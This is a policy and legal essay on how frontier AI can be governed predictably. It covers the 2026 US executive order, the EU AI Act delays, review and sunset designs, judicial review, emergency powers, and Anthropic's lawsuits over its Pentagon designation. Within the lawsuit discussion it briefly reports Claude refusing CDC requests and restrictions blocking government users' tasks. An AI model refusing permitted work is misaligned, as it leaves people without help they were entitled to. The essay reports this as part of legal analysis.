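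A rule's effect can change even when its text does not. Better algorithms are one cause of governance misspecification, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes another. The drafters of the EU's AI Act assumed that developers improve models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Companies then found that they could also get better answers by letting a finished model reason for longer. The Act counts compute used for training, and Caputo thinks covering these newer methods would stretch its wording quite far. The Act also regulates "models", while much of the risk may now come from agents, which combine a model with tools and other software. A legislature may therefore have to keep changing its rule to maintain the same level of safety.

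### The White House order on frontier models

In May 2026 the White House prepared an executive order on reviewing frontier models before release. It invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on May 21, then called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. President Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of" the order. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks had telephoned the president that morning without other officials knowing. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's worry that a voluntary review could become a licensing system and help China catch up.

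Trump signed the order on June 2, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. Most of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) concerns the government's own computer systems. Agencies had 30 days to strengthen their defences and to set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, for finding and patching software flaws. They had 60 days to do two things about frontier models:

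- The National Security Agency (NSA) and others would develop a classified benchmark of hacking skills, and the NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Agencies would design a voluntary framework. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would also get it early.

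The order rules out using this section to create any mandatory licence or preclearance. The 30 days are counted back from a model's release to other trusted partners, which may happen much earlier than the public release that Fortune (2026) described as the end of the period.

Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the order's text nearly identical to the draft that leaked in May. The main change was to cut the period of government access to 30 days. The draft had allowed up to 90, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* interprets the cut as a probable compromise between officials worried about security and officials worried about slowing the industry. It also doubts that the order changed much in practice, since most major developers had already agreed to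 let CAISI test their models. The order gives no reason for the 30-day period.

Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote their essay after the cancellation and before the signing. They accepted that the draft had drawbacks, since a 90-day wait is long in a fast-moving industry and a secret benchmark would help officials favor some of the companies hoping for early access over others. But they thought the government would stay involved in AI even if the order was cancelled. Officials would still get access to models through back channels, on terms set case by case, which the former White House adviser Dean Ball calls "opaque and essentially lawless". Businesses unsure whether the latest models were safe might hesitate to use them. And after a serious AI-enabled cyberattack, a White House under political pressure would improvise something much harsher than the mild process it had rejected.

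Something like this happened with the export directive of June 12, although no major attack had occurred. The new order did not prevent the directive. Agencies still had seven weeks to design the framework, so there was no settled process to follow, but a finished framework might not have helped much. The order states that it takes away no agency's legal authority and creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so officials unhappy with a voluntary review could always use a compulsory power instead. A mild process is probably better than none, but it stabilises policy only if officials have to use it.

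The White House finalised the framework in August but has since given outsiders little to plan around. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that it was still unpublished. A month later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration also declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. A developer that hasn't seen the framework cannot check whether officials follow the same steps every time.

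Conner's title calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system, which is what Sacks had warned of. This weakens the case that Frazier and Rozenshtein make to people who want little regulation. They could reasonably expect a mild process to grow, and prefer to risk an occasional improvised order. That risk is larger than it may seem, though, because a single call could lead the president to impose a policy as well as cancel one. Days before the cancelled signing, the political strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged him to make testing mandatory.

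Executive orders are a weak basis for long-term plans, because a president can revoke one by signing another. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office. Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that stability will have to come from Congress.

### The EU's new dates

The European Union changed its AI rules in the same period, but by legislation. Under the original AI Act, the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were to start on August 2, 2026. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, had until August 2, 2027. The technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, so in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under this proposal, the high-risk rules would start only once the Commission had confirmed that the standards and other support were ready,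 or on fixed final dates if those came first.

The European Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates because a variable start date would have left companies unsure when the rules would apply. The high-risk rules now start on December 2, 2027, a delay of sixteen months, and those for AI inside products start on August 2, 2028, a delay of twelve months. The duties of general-purpose model providers, which matter most to frontier developers, kept their original dates.

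The EU followed a stable procedure for its proposal to postpone the August 2026 deadline. Companies could read the proposal, follow the amendments and lobby for changes over several months, and nobody could cancel it informally. But the rule itself was unstable, because for months companies could not be sure whether the deadline would hold. Companies that gambled on a delay avoided the early spending of those that prepared on time. More may gamble next time, so even an orderly postponement makes the next deadline less believable.

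### Reviews, ratchets and sunsets

Lawmakers have several ways to let rules change without making them unpredictable. Each has a different effect if the people in charge do nothing, which is quite likely in a divided legislature or an overworked agency.

| Design | If nobody acts | Whose position this protects |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review of who is covered | The current threshold stays | Developers just outside it |
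| Ratchet (standards may rise but not fall) | The current standard stays | People who want at least today's level of safety |
| Sunset clause | The law expires | People who want less regulation |
| Delegated rulemaking | The agency's last rule stays; if it never wrote one, the duty may have no content | Developers at first, and later whoever won the last argument |

Anthropic (2026), in its June framework for legislation, proposes that an agency review at least once a year which developers the law covers. The law would initially cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and have either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development. The revenue figure would be adjusted for inflation, so it would change every year without a new decision. If the agency never changed the other criteria, growth in the industry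 would push more companies over the financial thresholds, but a company that built a dangerous model with little compute would still not be covered.

The effect of a review also depends on who can act on it. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Anthropic suggests that the agency it proposes might write rules to keep up with the technology, with safeguards against "overbroad discretion". That would make the rules easier to change and more dependent on who runs the agency.

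In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that a regulator set minimum safety standards and update them in regular cycles. The standards could "never fall below a level already set". This limit applies to the safety margin, not to each technical requirement. If a ten-hour automated test caught as many dangers as 1,000 hours of expert testing, the regulator could presumably accept the shorter test, but it could not lower the margin on the grounds that it now thought the danger was exaggerated.

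A ratchet, which lets a regulator raise a standard but never lower it, makes some mistakes permanent. Suppose the right level for a standard is 50, and at each review the regulator is equally likely to estimate it at 40 or 60. A regulator that could move the standard in either direction would set it too high about half the time and too low the other half. Under a ratchet, a single high estimate fixes the standard at 60. After four reviews, the chance that the standard is stuck there is 15 in 16, even though the regulator was never biased.

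ARI could answer that setting a standard too low is worse than setting it too high, because a low standard might permit a catastrophe, while a high one mostly wastes money and time. The ratchet would also fix an existing instability, since developers can now weaken their own safety commitments whenever they like. These arguments are good ones for someone who already thinks the danger is large, but someone who doesn't will see the ratchet as a way to win future policy debates in advance.

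ARI's plan also contains a sunset clause. Its safety standards could only rise while the regime lasted, but the whole regime would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Congress's auditors would review it before then. Nine years is long enough for many training runs, so the clause would unsettle developers' plans mainly near the end. Laws can expire even when nearly everyone supports them. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend a federal programme that protected chemical plants from terrorists, but one senator objected to a quick vote in the Senate and the programme lapsed.

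In delegated rulemaking, the legislature settles the main questions and an agency fills in the details. ARI would use it for quarterly reports on how far developers have automated their own research. Congress would set the broad categories, and the regulator would choose the measurements and filing deadlines. The EU uses a similar method for its compute threshold, which the Commission must amend when technology makes that necessary. An amendment takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object within three months. In the United States, the proposed REINS Act would instead prevent major federal rules from taking effect until Congress approved them.

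### How quickly agencies can change rules

In 1992 the legal scholar Thomas McGarity argued, in "Some Thoughts on 'Deossifying' the Rulemaking Process", that American rulemaking was becoming rigid, or "ossified". Courts could strike down a rule if the agency had failed to answer an important objection, so agencies spent years building a record to answer every objection. Presidents and Congress also required more reviews and economic analyses. McGarity thought that agencies responded by writing fewer rules, leaving outdated ones alone, and making policy through informal guidance instead. If he was right, too much procedure can lead officials to make the unannounced, case-by-case decisions that the procedure was meant to prevent.

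The legal scholar Jason Yackee and the political scientist Susan Yackee tested the claim and found much less delay than McGarity's account suggests. "Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance" (2010) used records of federal rules from 1983 to 2006 and found that agencies issued many rules and finished most of them fairly quickly. Extra procedural requirements did not generally slow agencies down, and rules subject to them were sometimes finished faster, though this effect seemed to fade over time. In "Testing the Ossification Thesis" (2012), the Yackees studied Interior Department rules from 1950 to 1990, when most of the new procedures were introduced. They again found little evidence of a serious or widespread problem.

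The legal scholar Richard Pierce replied that the Interior Department writes few of the costly, contested rules that worried McGarity. Its rules include the duck-hunting seasons it sets each year. The studies also could not count rules that an agency never attempted because the work looked hopeless. Important rules seem to take much longer than ordinary ones. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined 16 significant rules as case studies, not a random sample, and found that they took about four years on average, with a range from one year to nearly fourteen. In 2012 it found that 58 workplace safety standards had taken more than seven years on average. A contested federal standard for testing AI models would probably resemble a workplace safety standard more than an annual hunting rule.

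Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, who favour strict controls on AI, set out the steps an AI agency would normally follow. White House review of a significant draft rule can take 90 days. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and sometimes 180. A second White House review can take another 90 days. A major rule must then wait 60 days before taking effect. With 60 days for comments, these steps can add up to 300 days, not counting the time to do the research, draft the rule or answer the comments. Any standard forms that developers must fill in need a separate clearance, which Mark and Scher put at up to 208 days. They list another 60 days for the White House budget office's own review, though some of this work could overlap with the rest.

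AI companies release models much faster than agencies make rules. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who observed that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, about 20 models would come out during the 300 days, and nearly 100 during a four-year rulemaking. The three months may have been unusually busy, but the problem would remain at half that pace. The yearly review that Anthropic proposes would also be hard to combine with ordinary rulemaking. If the agency changed the threshold after every review and used the full 300 days, it would have 65 days a year left to decide what the change should be.

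Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing from much of this procedure. That would let the regulator keep up with the technology, but developers would get less warning of changes and less chance to argue against them. A narrower exemption might preserve more of both. Congress could let the agency change a few listed numbers within set limits after 30 days of comment, and keep the full procedure for new duties. Developers would then know which parts of the law could change quickly and by how much.

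### Is stability neutral?

Arguments for legal stability help whoever prefers the existing law. The United States has no federal safety statute for frontier AI, so calls for slow, careful change mostly help people who want light regulation. In Europe, where the law is stricter, civil-society groups used similar arguments to oppose postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems.

The same American procedure has also protected strict rules. In 1981 the Reagan administration dropped a regulation that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the agency had not adequately explained its decision. An agency must give good reasons for repealing a rule as well as for making one, so procedures that slow regulation can also slow deregulation. Stability is therefore fairly neutral between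 strict and lax rules, but its effect in any particular year is not neutral, because it makes the law already in force harder to replace.

Defenders of stability can reply that the procedure should stay fixed, not the rule. If people can tighten and loosen a law through the same known steps, neither side has a permanent advantage. This reply is right about the worst form of the bias, a rule that nobody can change. Both sides can also test any proposal by asking whether loosening the rule would take the same steps as tightening it. ARI's ratchet would fail, and so would a law that let officials impose a restriction overnight but required a year of hearings to lift it.

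Even a symmetrical procedure takes time, and the old rule applies to a changing industry until it finishes. A compute threshold weakens as algorithms improve, so delay benefits people who want light regulation. A threshold set in dollars can become stricter over time. ARI would cover developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training and have trained a model with 10^26 operations. As spending and computing power grow, more companies will meet both conditions without any change to the law's text. Whether delay favours strict or lax regulation therefore depends partly on the threshold's units.

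A legislature can reduce this drift by writing scheduled changes into the rule. It could start a compute threshold at 10^26 operations and lower it by a third every year, to about 6.7 × 10^25 in the second year and 4.4 × 10^25 in the third. Developers could then calculate the threshold for any future training run, and the legislature wouldn't have to vote on each update. It would still have to choose the rate. People who expect algorithms to improve quickly will want the threshold to fall by more than a third each year, while people who think most of the newly covered models will be harmless won't want it to fall at all.

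## Judicial review and emergency powers

A law can be public, clear and stable and still protect a developer badly if no court will check how officials apply it. Raz and Waldron both put access to a court on their lists for this reason. But a right to sue may be worth a great deal or almost nothing, depending on the answers to five questions:

1. Who may sue? A developer whose model the regulator has blocked almost certainly can. Its customers, and people who fear a model that the regulator has allowed, may not be able to.
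2. When? A court may refuse to hear the case until the regulator has made a final decision, and the developer may then have only weeks to file.
3. On what record? The judge may look only at the documents the regulator had when it decided, or may hear new evidence as well.
4. Under which standard of review? The judge may defer to the regulator almost completely, decide the matter afresh, or do something in between.
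5. Does the order stand in the meantime? If it does, a developer may win its case after the model has become obsolete.

In the United States, a person harmed by a final agency decision can generally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act within six years. The judge reviews the agency's own record to decide whether the decision was "arbitrary" or otherwise unlawful. The decision stays in effect during the case unless the judge suspends it, which depends mainly on who seems likely to win and whether waiting would cause irreparable harm.

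The fifth question matters more for AI models than for most products. Two lawsuits that Anthropic brought in 2026 reached judgment six and nearly seven months after the government's decisions, and the company released a new generation of models while it waited.

### One blocked model and three precedents

Suppose Congress lets a regulator block any model that "substantially increases" the risk of a mass-casualty attack. The regulator gives 40 volunteers with no training in biology a set of laboratory tasks that someone making a dangerous virus would have to master. Of the 20 who use a developer's new model, 12 succeed, compared with 7 of the 20 who use only a search engine. The developer has run a larger trial, in which 41 of 100 volunteers succeeded with the model and 38 of 100 without it. The regulator blocks the model, and the developer sues.

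The first precedent is *State Farm* (1983), the airbag case, which requires an agency to give good reasons. The Northern District of California quoted the test in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). A decision is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem", or gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence. A regulator that never mentioned the developer's larger trial would probably lose. It would probably win if it explained that the developer had tested the model with its safeguards on, and that attackers can often get round safeguards. Even a loss might only delay the order, because an agency can usually make the same decision again with better reasons.

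*Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), decided in the same month, strengthens the regulator's position. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would never leak. Environmental groups objected that nobody could be sure of this. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption, reasoning that when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science", a court must generally be "at its most deferential". For the same reason, a judge would probably let the regulator decide whether a small trial with a large gap is a better guide than a large trial with a small one, even though a gap of five people between groups this small could easily be luck.

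The developer's best chance may be to challenge the regulator's reading of the statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. Previously, they had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear one. The statute in the hypothetical case does not specify a baseline for measuring the risk a model adds. The regulator used a search engine. If the right baseline is the other AI models already on sale, and five of those help novices just as much, the new model adds little danger and the order fails. The judge would choose between these readings without deferring to the regulator. Anthropic raised the same issue in June, when it argued that other models could reproduce the attack that had worried officials.

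A judge's reading of two words could therefore decide a dispute about biology. Congress can prevent this because, under *Loper Bright*, a statute may expressly leave a term for the agency to define within limits. If the statute covered models that increase the risk "substantially, as the regulator defines by rule", the judge would check only that the definition was within those limits and that the regulator had reached it through reasoned decision-making.

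Four standards of review would treat the invented order quite differently:

| Standard | What the judge asks | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding afresh | Does the evidence show that the model substantially increases the risk? | Uncertain; it depends on which trial the judge believes |
| Substantial evidence | Could a reasonable person have reached the regulator's conclusion? | Order probably upheld |
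| Arbitrary and capricious | Did the regulator consider the important evidence and explain its choice? | Order upheld if the regulator dealt with the larger trial |
| Ultra vires (beyond legal power) | Did the regulator plainly break a specific command in the statute? | Order almost certainly upheld |

The last standard applies when Congress has taken ordinary review away.

### When Congress removes ordinary review

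Officials used export controls against Anthropic's models in June. Congress has exempted functions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review, with two exceptions for proceedings to impose penalties (50 U.S.C. § 4821). A company can therefore get a formal hearing if the Commerce Department wants to fine it for disobeying an order, but has no right to one when the department issues the order. The National Academies noted that the export statute of 1979 already exempted the department from ordinary judicial review.

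A company can still argue that the department acted ultra vires. To succeed, it must show that Congress has not expressly barred all review, that no other procedure for review exists, and that the agency plainly exceeded its powers by breaking a "clear and mandatory" prohibition. The first two conditions are easy to meet under the export statute. The third is so hard that the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.

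FedEx tried to get round this after the Commerce Department accused it of helping to make 53 illegal exports and held that it could be liable even without knowing that they were illegal. FedEx argued that Congress had removed only one kind of lawsuit, so the court should still interpret the statute in the usual way. In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, Judge Millett (2022) refused because this would have recreated the lawsuit that Congress had prohibited, and said that "garden-variety errors of law or fact" were not enough.

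A second decision that month further reduced companies' chances. Because of alleged forced labour, the department had put a spinning mill in Xinjiang on a list of foreign companies that generally cannot receive American exports. The mill denied the allegation and pointed out that the statute's instructions for the list refer to weapons, terrorism, threatening military programmes and critical infrastructure, but not to human rights. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, Judge Katsas (2022) relied on a separate clause that lets the department take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the statute. He also gave the department extra deference because the case involved national security and foreign policy, and questioned whether breaking its own regulations could ever count as ultra vires.

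This would have badly weakened a challenge to the June directive. The challenge's strongest argument was probably that the department's regulations do not treat a conversation with a chatbot as an export. That argument would have had a good chance in an ordinary case. After *Changji Esquel*, a judge might not consider it, and the clause on "any other action" could have supplied whatever authority the regulations lacked. *Loper Bright* has since made the exclusion matter more, because a company with ordinary review now gets a judge's independent reading of the statute, while an exporter still has to prove an extreme error.

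Other developers are in an even weaker position. Just Security pointed out that the department does not publish its letters to individual companies, so other developers can't challenge a policy they have never seen.

Constitutional claims survive because Section 4821 excludes parts of the Administrative Procedure Act but does not mention the Constitution, and in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) the Supreme Court refused to read a statute as barring constitutional claims unless Congress had made that intention clear. A developer could therefore still argue that officials denied it a fair procedure or violated its freedom of speech. FedEx also brought a constitutional claim, arguing that liability without knowledge was unfair in substance, but the trial court rejected it because the rule had a rational basis. Constitutional claims do not cover many of the mistakes that ordinary review exists to catch.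 For example, an official who gave a developer a fair hearing but then badly misread a test result would probably not have violated the Constitution.

### Anthropic's two lawsuits

Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, led to two rulings with opposite results on nearly the same facts. The dispute began because Anthropic wanted to keep restrictions that the department wanted removed. It was about government purchasing, and the government's measures were not safety rules. No official ordered Anthropic to make its AI model Claude safer or stopped the company from selling it to the public.

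In late 2025 the Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even on unrelated work.

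The department then made formal designations under two statutes. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) states that it did not receive one determination, dated March 3, until March 19. Under one statute, a supplier must file any challenge directly in the D.C. Circuit and has 60 days to do so. The other has no such provision, so Anthropic challenged that designation, along with the orders of February 27, in a federal trial court in San Francisco. It argued that the government had punished it for its speech, denied it due process and acted arbitrarily and beyond its legal authority.

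On August 27 the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three measures it was meant to support. In it, the government warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Because the judge could look beyond the government's record on the constitutional claims, Anthropic could submit statements from its chief science officer and another executive. They explained that a model does not change once the department has installed it, and that the company cannot access it afterward. The government did not dispute this. Anthropic could have corrected the mistake in a day if anyone had shown it the memo first, which is a good practical argument for the hearings Waldron insists on.

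The judge also found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them in public. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and the memo cited its statements to the press as a reason not to trust it. The department had also kept negotiating, and told Anthropic shortly after the designation that a deal was very close, which officials who really expected sabotage would have been unlikely to do. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

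On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, found "ample support" for the department's view. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users, and a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would work as needed. On the free speech claim, the majority concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company had called for more AI regulation. It also found that the department had satisfied due process by promptly explaining its decision and then letting Anthropic contest it.

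The two courts were judging different measures under different statutes, so their rulings do not strictly contradict each other. The D.C. Circuit considered only whether the department could keep Claude out of its own supply chain. The California case included a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors. The government's lawyers had tried to narrow these measures in court. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said contractors could still use Claude for other customers.

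The judges also differed over how far to trust officials about a technical risk. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The California judge thought this proved little, because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The majority in Washington treated refusals of government requests as evidence of a national security risk.

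The courts also disagreed about whether to suspend the measures while the cases were pending. The California court suspended the measures before it on March 26. In April, a panel of the D.C. Circuit refused to do the same. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted by MeriTalk, against interference with the military during a conflict. As a result, one designation was suspended for months while the other remained in force.

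After the September ruling, the department could lawfully exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them, but the broader measures were unlawful. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering further review. The government was expected to appeal the California decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

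A safety regulator could use only part of the government's winning argument, because courts let a customer refuse a product for many reasons that would not justify banning it. A regulator that publicly called a model dangerous and barred its sale would also harm a company's reputation and take away its right to do business. In an August 2026 case about Hesai, a Chinese company, the D.C. Circuit held that the government must normally disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company respond before imposing such harms, unless it can show a particular need for urgency.

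### Going to court before blocking

A statute can require officials to go to court before they act. Anthropic suggests this in its June 2026 framework for legislation, as one of several safeguards on a power to block models. The agency could not impose a remedy itself and would have to sue for one. It could not sue on the basis of its own view of the risk, but only over a listed violation:

- The developer has not completed and published the required safety documents and outside evaluation.
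- The outside evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment, or the evaluator, found that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards.

The possible remedies are fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation, and, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. The developer could challenge a remedy through expedited review. Anthropic offers the safeguards as options that legislators can combine, so it has not committed itself to all of them.

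Requiring the agency to sue changes the answers to two of the five questions. The model stays available until the agency wins, unless a judge orders otherwise. The judge also decides afresh, since there is no earlier agency decision to defer to, and *Baltimore Gas* would help the agency much less.

The list of violations then means that the judge doesn't have to assess most of the science. In the invented case, the regulator's trial of 40 volunteers would not be a ground for suing. The agency would need a finding of significant risk from the developer or its evaluator, and a judge doesn't need to know any biology to establish whether an evaluator made such a finding. Under Anthropic's plan, the evaluator would still have to weigh the two trials, and the developer would normally choose the evaluator. Because companies might shop for lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggests that the government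 could rate them and assign highly rated ones at random in high-stakes cases.

### Blocking first, with a judge soon after

Even a fast lawsuit may be too slow if a model is already helping attackers. For imminent catastrophic risks, Anthropic would accept provisional remedies that end after a set period unless a court upholds them.

ARI gives a fuller plan for such emergencies. Only senior officials in offices named by the statute could use the power. They could halt a model's development, internal use or release, and recall a model already in service. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would then remain in force during an expedited review, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, a court would need "substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm".

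Under such a law, the June directive, which lasted eighteen days, would have expired after three unless officials had gone to court. They might well have won an extension, but they would have had to write down within those three days what they thought the danger was.

An order can be upheld on a low standard of evidence, but the evidence must show that severe harm is imminent, which is demanding. In American law, "substantial evidence" means enough for a reasonable person to accept a conclusion, even if it does not show that the conclusion is probably true. The regulator's small trial could meet that standard for the claim that the model helps novices. It would be much weaker evidence that severe harm was imminent, since nobody in the trial was planning an attack. ARI might therefore be unable to use its emergency power to block the hypothetical model, though it might be able to block one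 that criminals were already using.

Under both plans, an order eventually expires if the court does not act, which protects a developer from an indefinite emergency. A statute would also have to stop officials from issuing a new order each time one expired, or a company could spend a month under ten successive 72-hour orders.

### Can courts check officials in an emergency?

The Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule would expect little from either plan. His paper "Our Schmittian Administrative Law" (2009) draws on Carl Schmitt, a German jurist and Nazi Party member who had argued that no legislature can foresee what an emergency will require. Vermeule argues that American administrative law contains two kinds of gap, which he describes in terms borrowed from the legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus. In a "black hole", a statute exempts officials from legal limits altogether. In a "grey hole",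 review exists on paper but is so weak that officials can do as they please.

Vermeule thinks grey holes are unavoidable because the law relies on flexible words such as "arbitrary", "reasonable" and "good cause". Judges can apply these words more loosely without announcing a change in the law. They usually do so in an emergency, because they know less than government officials and do not want the blame if an attack follows. The export statute comes close to a black hole, at least for non-constitutional claims. The D.C. Circuit's refusal in April to suspend Anthropic's designation looks more like a grey hole, since the panel cited a military conflict, which would have counted against almost any company.

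A special court for emergencies might not help. From 1979 to 2012, the court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance in the United States received about 34,000 applications and rejected 11. Those figures may exaggerate the court's deference, because it made the government change some applications and officials presumably withheld others they expected to lose. The court also normally heard only from the government, whereas under ARI's plan the developer would presumably be in court to argue back, with better knowledge of the model than the officials have.

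Dyzenhaus accepts that grey holes exist but draws the opposite lesson, and thinks that judges should insist on real reasons even in an emergency. He considers grey holes worse than black holes because they make lawless decisions look legal. The legal scholar Evan Criddle replied to Vermeule in "Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law" (2010), arguing that the holes are not inevitable and that lawmakers and judges can repair them.

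Courts have sometimes blocked executive action that the government justified on national security grounds. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The California court suspended the government's measures against Anthropic within a month, and later wrote that national security is "not a blank check". Vermeule's claim is too strong if it means that judges always defer, but it is quite plausible as a prediction about most judges in the first days of an emergency. Drafters of an AI law should probably assume that an official who warns of imminent catastrophe will get the first extension.

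Even on that assumption, the 72-hour rule would do some good, because officials would have to write down their reasons while events were fresh, and a court could later compare those reasons with what happened. In California, the judge determined the government's motives mainly by comparing a late memo with what officials had said and done at the time.

### When blocking a model restrains speech

Most of the review described so far concerns how officials reached a decision, but a free-speech claim may require the court to consider whether the decision was worth making.

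A prior restraint is a government order that stops people from publishing something, rather than punishing them afterwards. American courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. Mark and Scher think two kinds of AI regulation could count as prior restraints.

The first is a ban on publishing AI research, for instance by classifying it as secret. To defend one, the government would have to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", a test from the 1971 case in which newspapers won the right to publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government rarely meets this test. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material. The destructive power of hydrogen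 bombs had already been demonstrated by then, and Mark and Scher doubt that a court would treat a speculative risk from AI research the same way.

The second is a licence to release a model. Courts allow licences for speech if the law sets clear standards, requires prompt decisions, gives applicants access to a court and makes the government justify a refusal. Fuller's and Waldron's lists already include most of these conditions, so a well-drafted licensing law would meet most of them. But if the regulator's tests depend on the content of a model's output, such as whether it includes instructions for making a pathogen, a court may treat the law as regulating the content of speech. The government would then have to show that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral law needs only a substantial connection to an important interest.

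None of this applies unless releasing a model is speech, which is unsettled. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the program's source code, which programmers can read, was protected expression, but did not extend the holding to object code, which only machines use. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Mark and Scher conclude that the Constitution probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, which engineers write and discuss, but not the model's weights, which nobody can read. They think it probably also protects a model's answers, as the user's speech. A critic could object that a language model's whole function is to produce speech, so separating the machine from the expression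 makes little sense.

How a court classifies the hypothetical order determines who judges the science. If the order regulates a dangerous machine, a judge will let the regulator choose between the two trials. If it restricts the content of speech, the judge has to ask whether the danger is serious enough to justify it, and whether a better filter or a limited release would have prevented the danger. People who agreed on procedure were trying to set aside these questions about risk and cost. Choosing a thin definition of the rule of law could avoid Dworkin's view that it depends on what rights people really have, but constitutional law raises the same issue here.

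Free-speech review also makes some risks easier to regulate than others. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach designated terrorist groups even peaceful ways of settling disputes. It did not require proof that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think a court could apply the same reasoning to a model that helps people make biological weapons, but might find the risk of losing control of an AI too abstract.

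Courts can decide some free-speech claims without judging how dangerous AI is. In the California case, the court only had to decide why officials had punished Anthropic. A ban on retaliation protects companies whether they campaign for or against strict laws, so both sides have good reason to support it.

### Whose judgment prevails

Judicial review is neutral about the content of a law in the sense that judges can enforce a disclosure law, a licensing law or a total ban, and can strike down an order under any of them if officials ignored the statute. Supporters of strict and lax regulation could agree fairly easily that officials should give written reasons, keep a proper record and face a quick hearing. They will find it harder to agree on the standard of review, because it determines whose opinion counts when scientists disagree.

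Suppose a regulator blocks 20 models, ten dangerous and ten harmless, but nobody knows which are which. Deferential judges uphold nine in ten orders for each kind, so they release one dangerous model and one harmless one. More searching judges hear experts from both sides and decide correctly 70 percent of the time, so they release three dangerous models and seven harmless ones. Searching review therefore frees six more harmless models but also two more dangerous ones. It is worth having if releasing a dangerous model is less than three times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Someone who expects a dangerous model to cause a minor fraud wave may accept that trade, but would not if they expected a pandemic.

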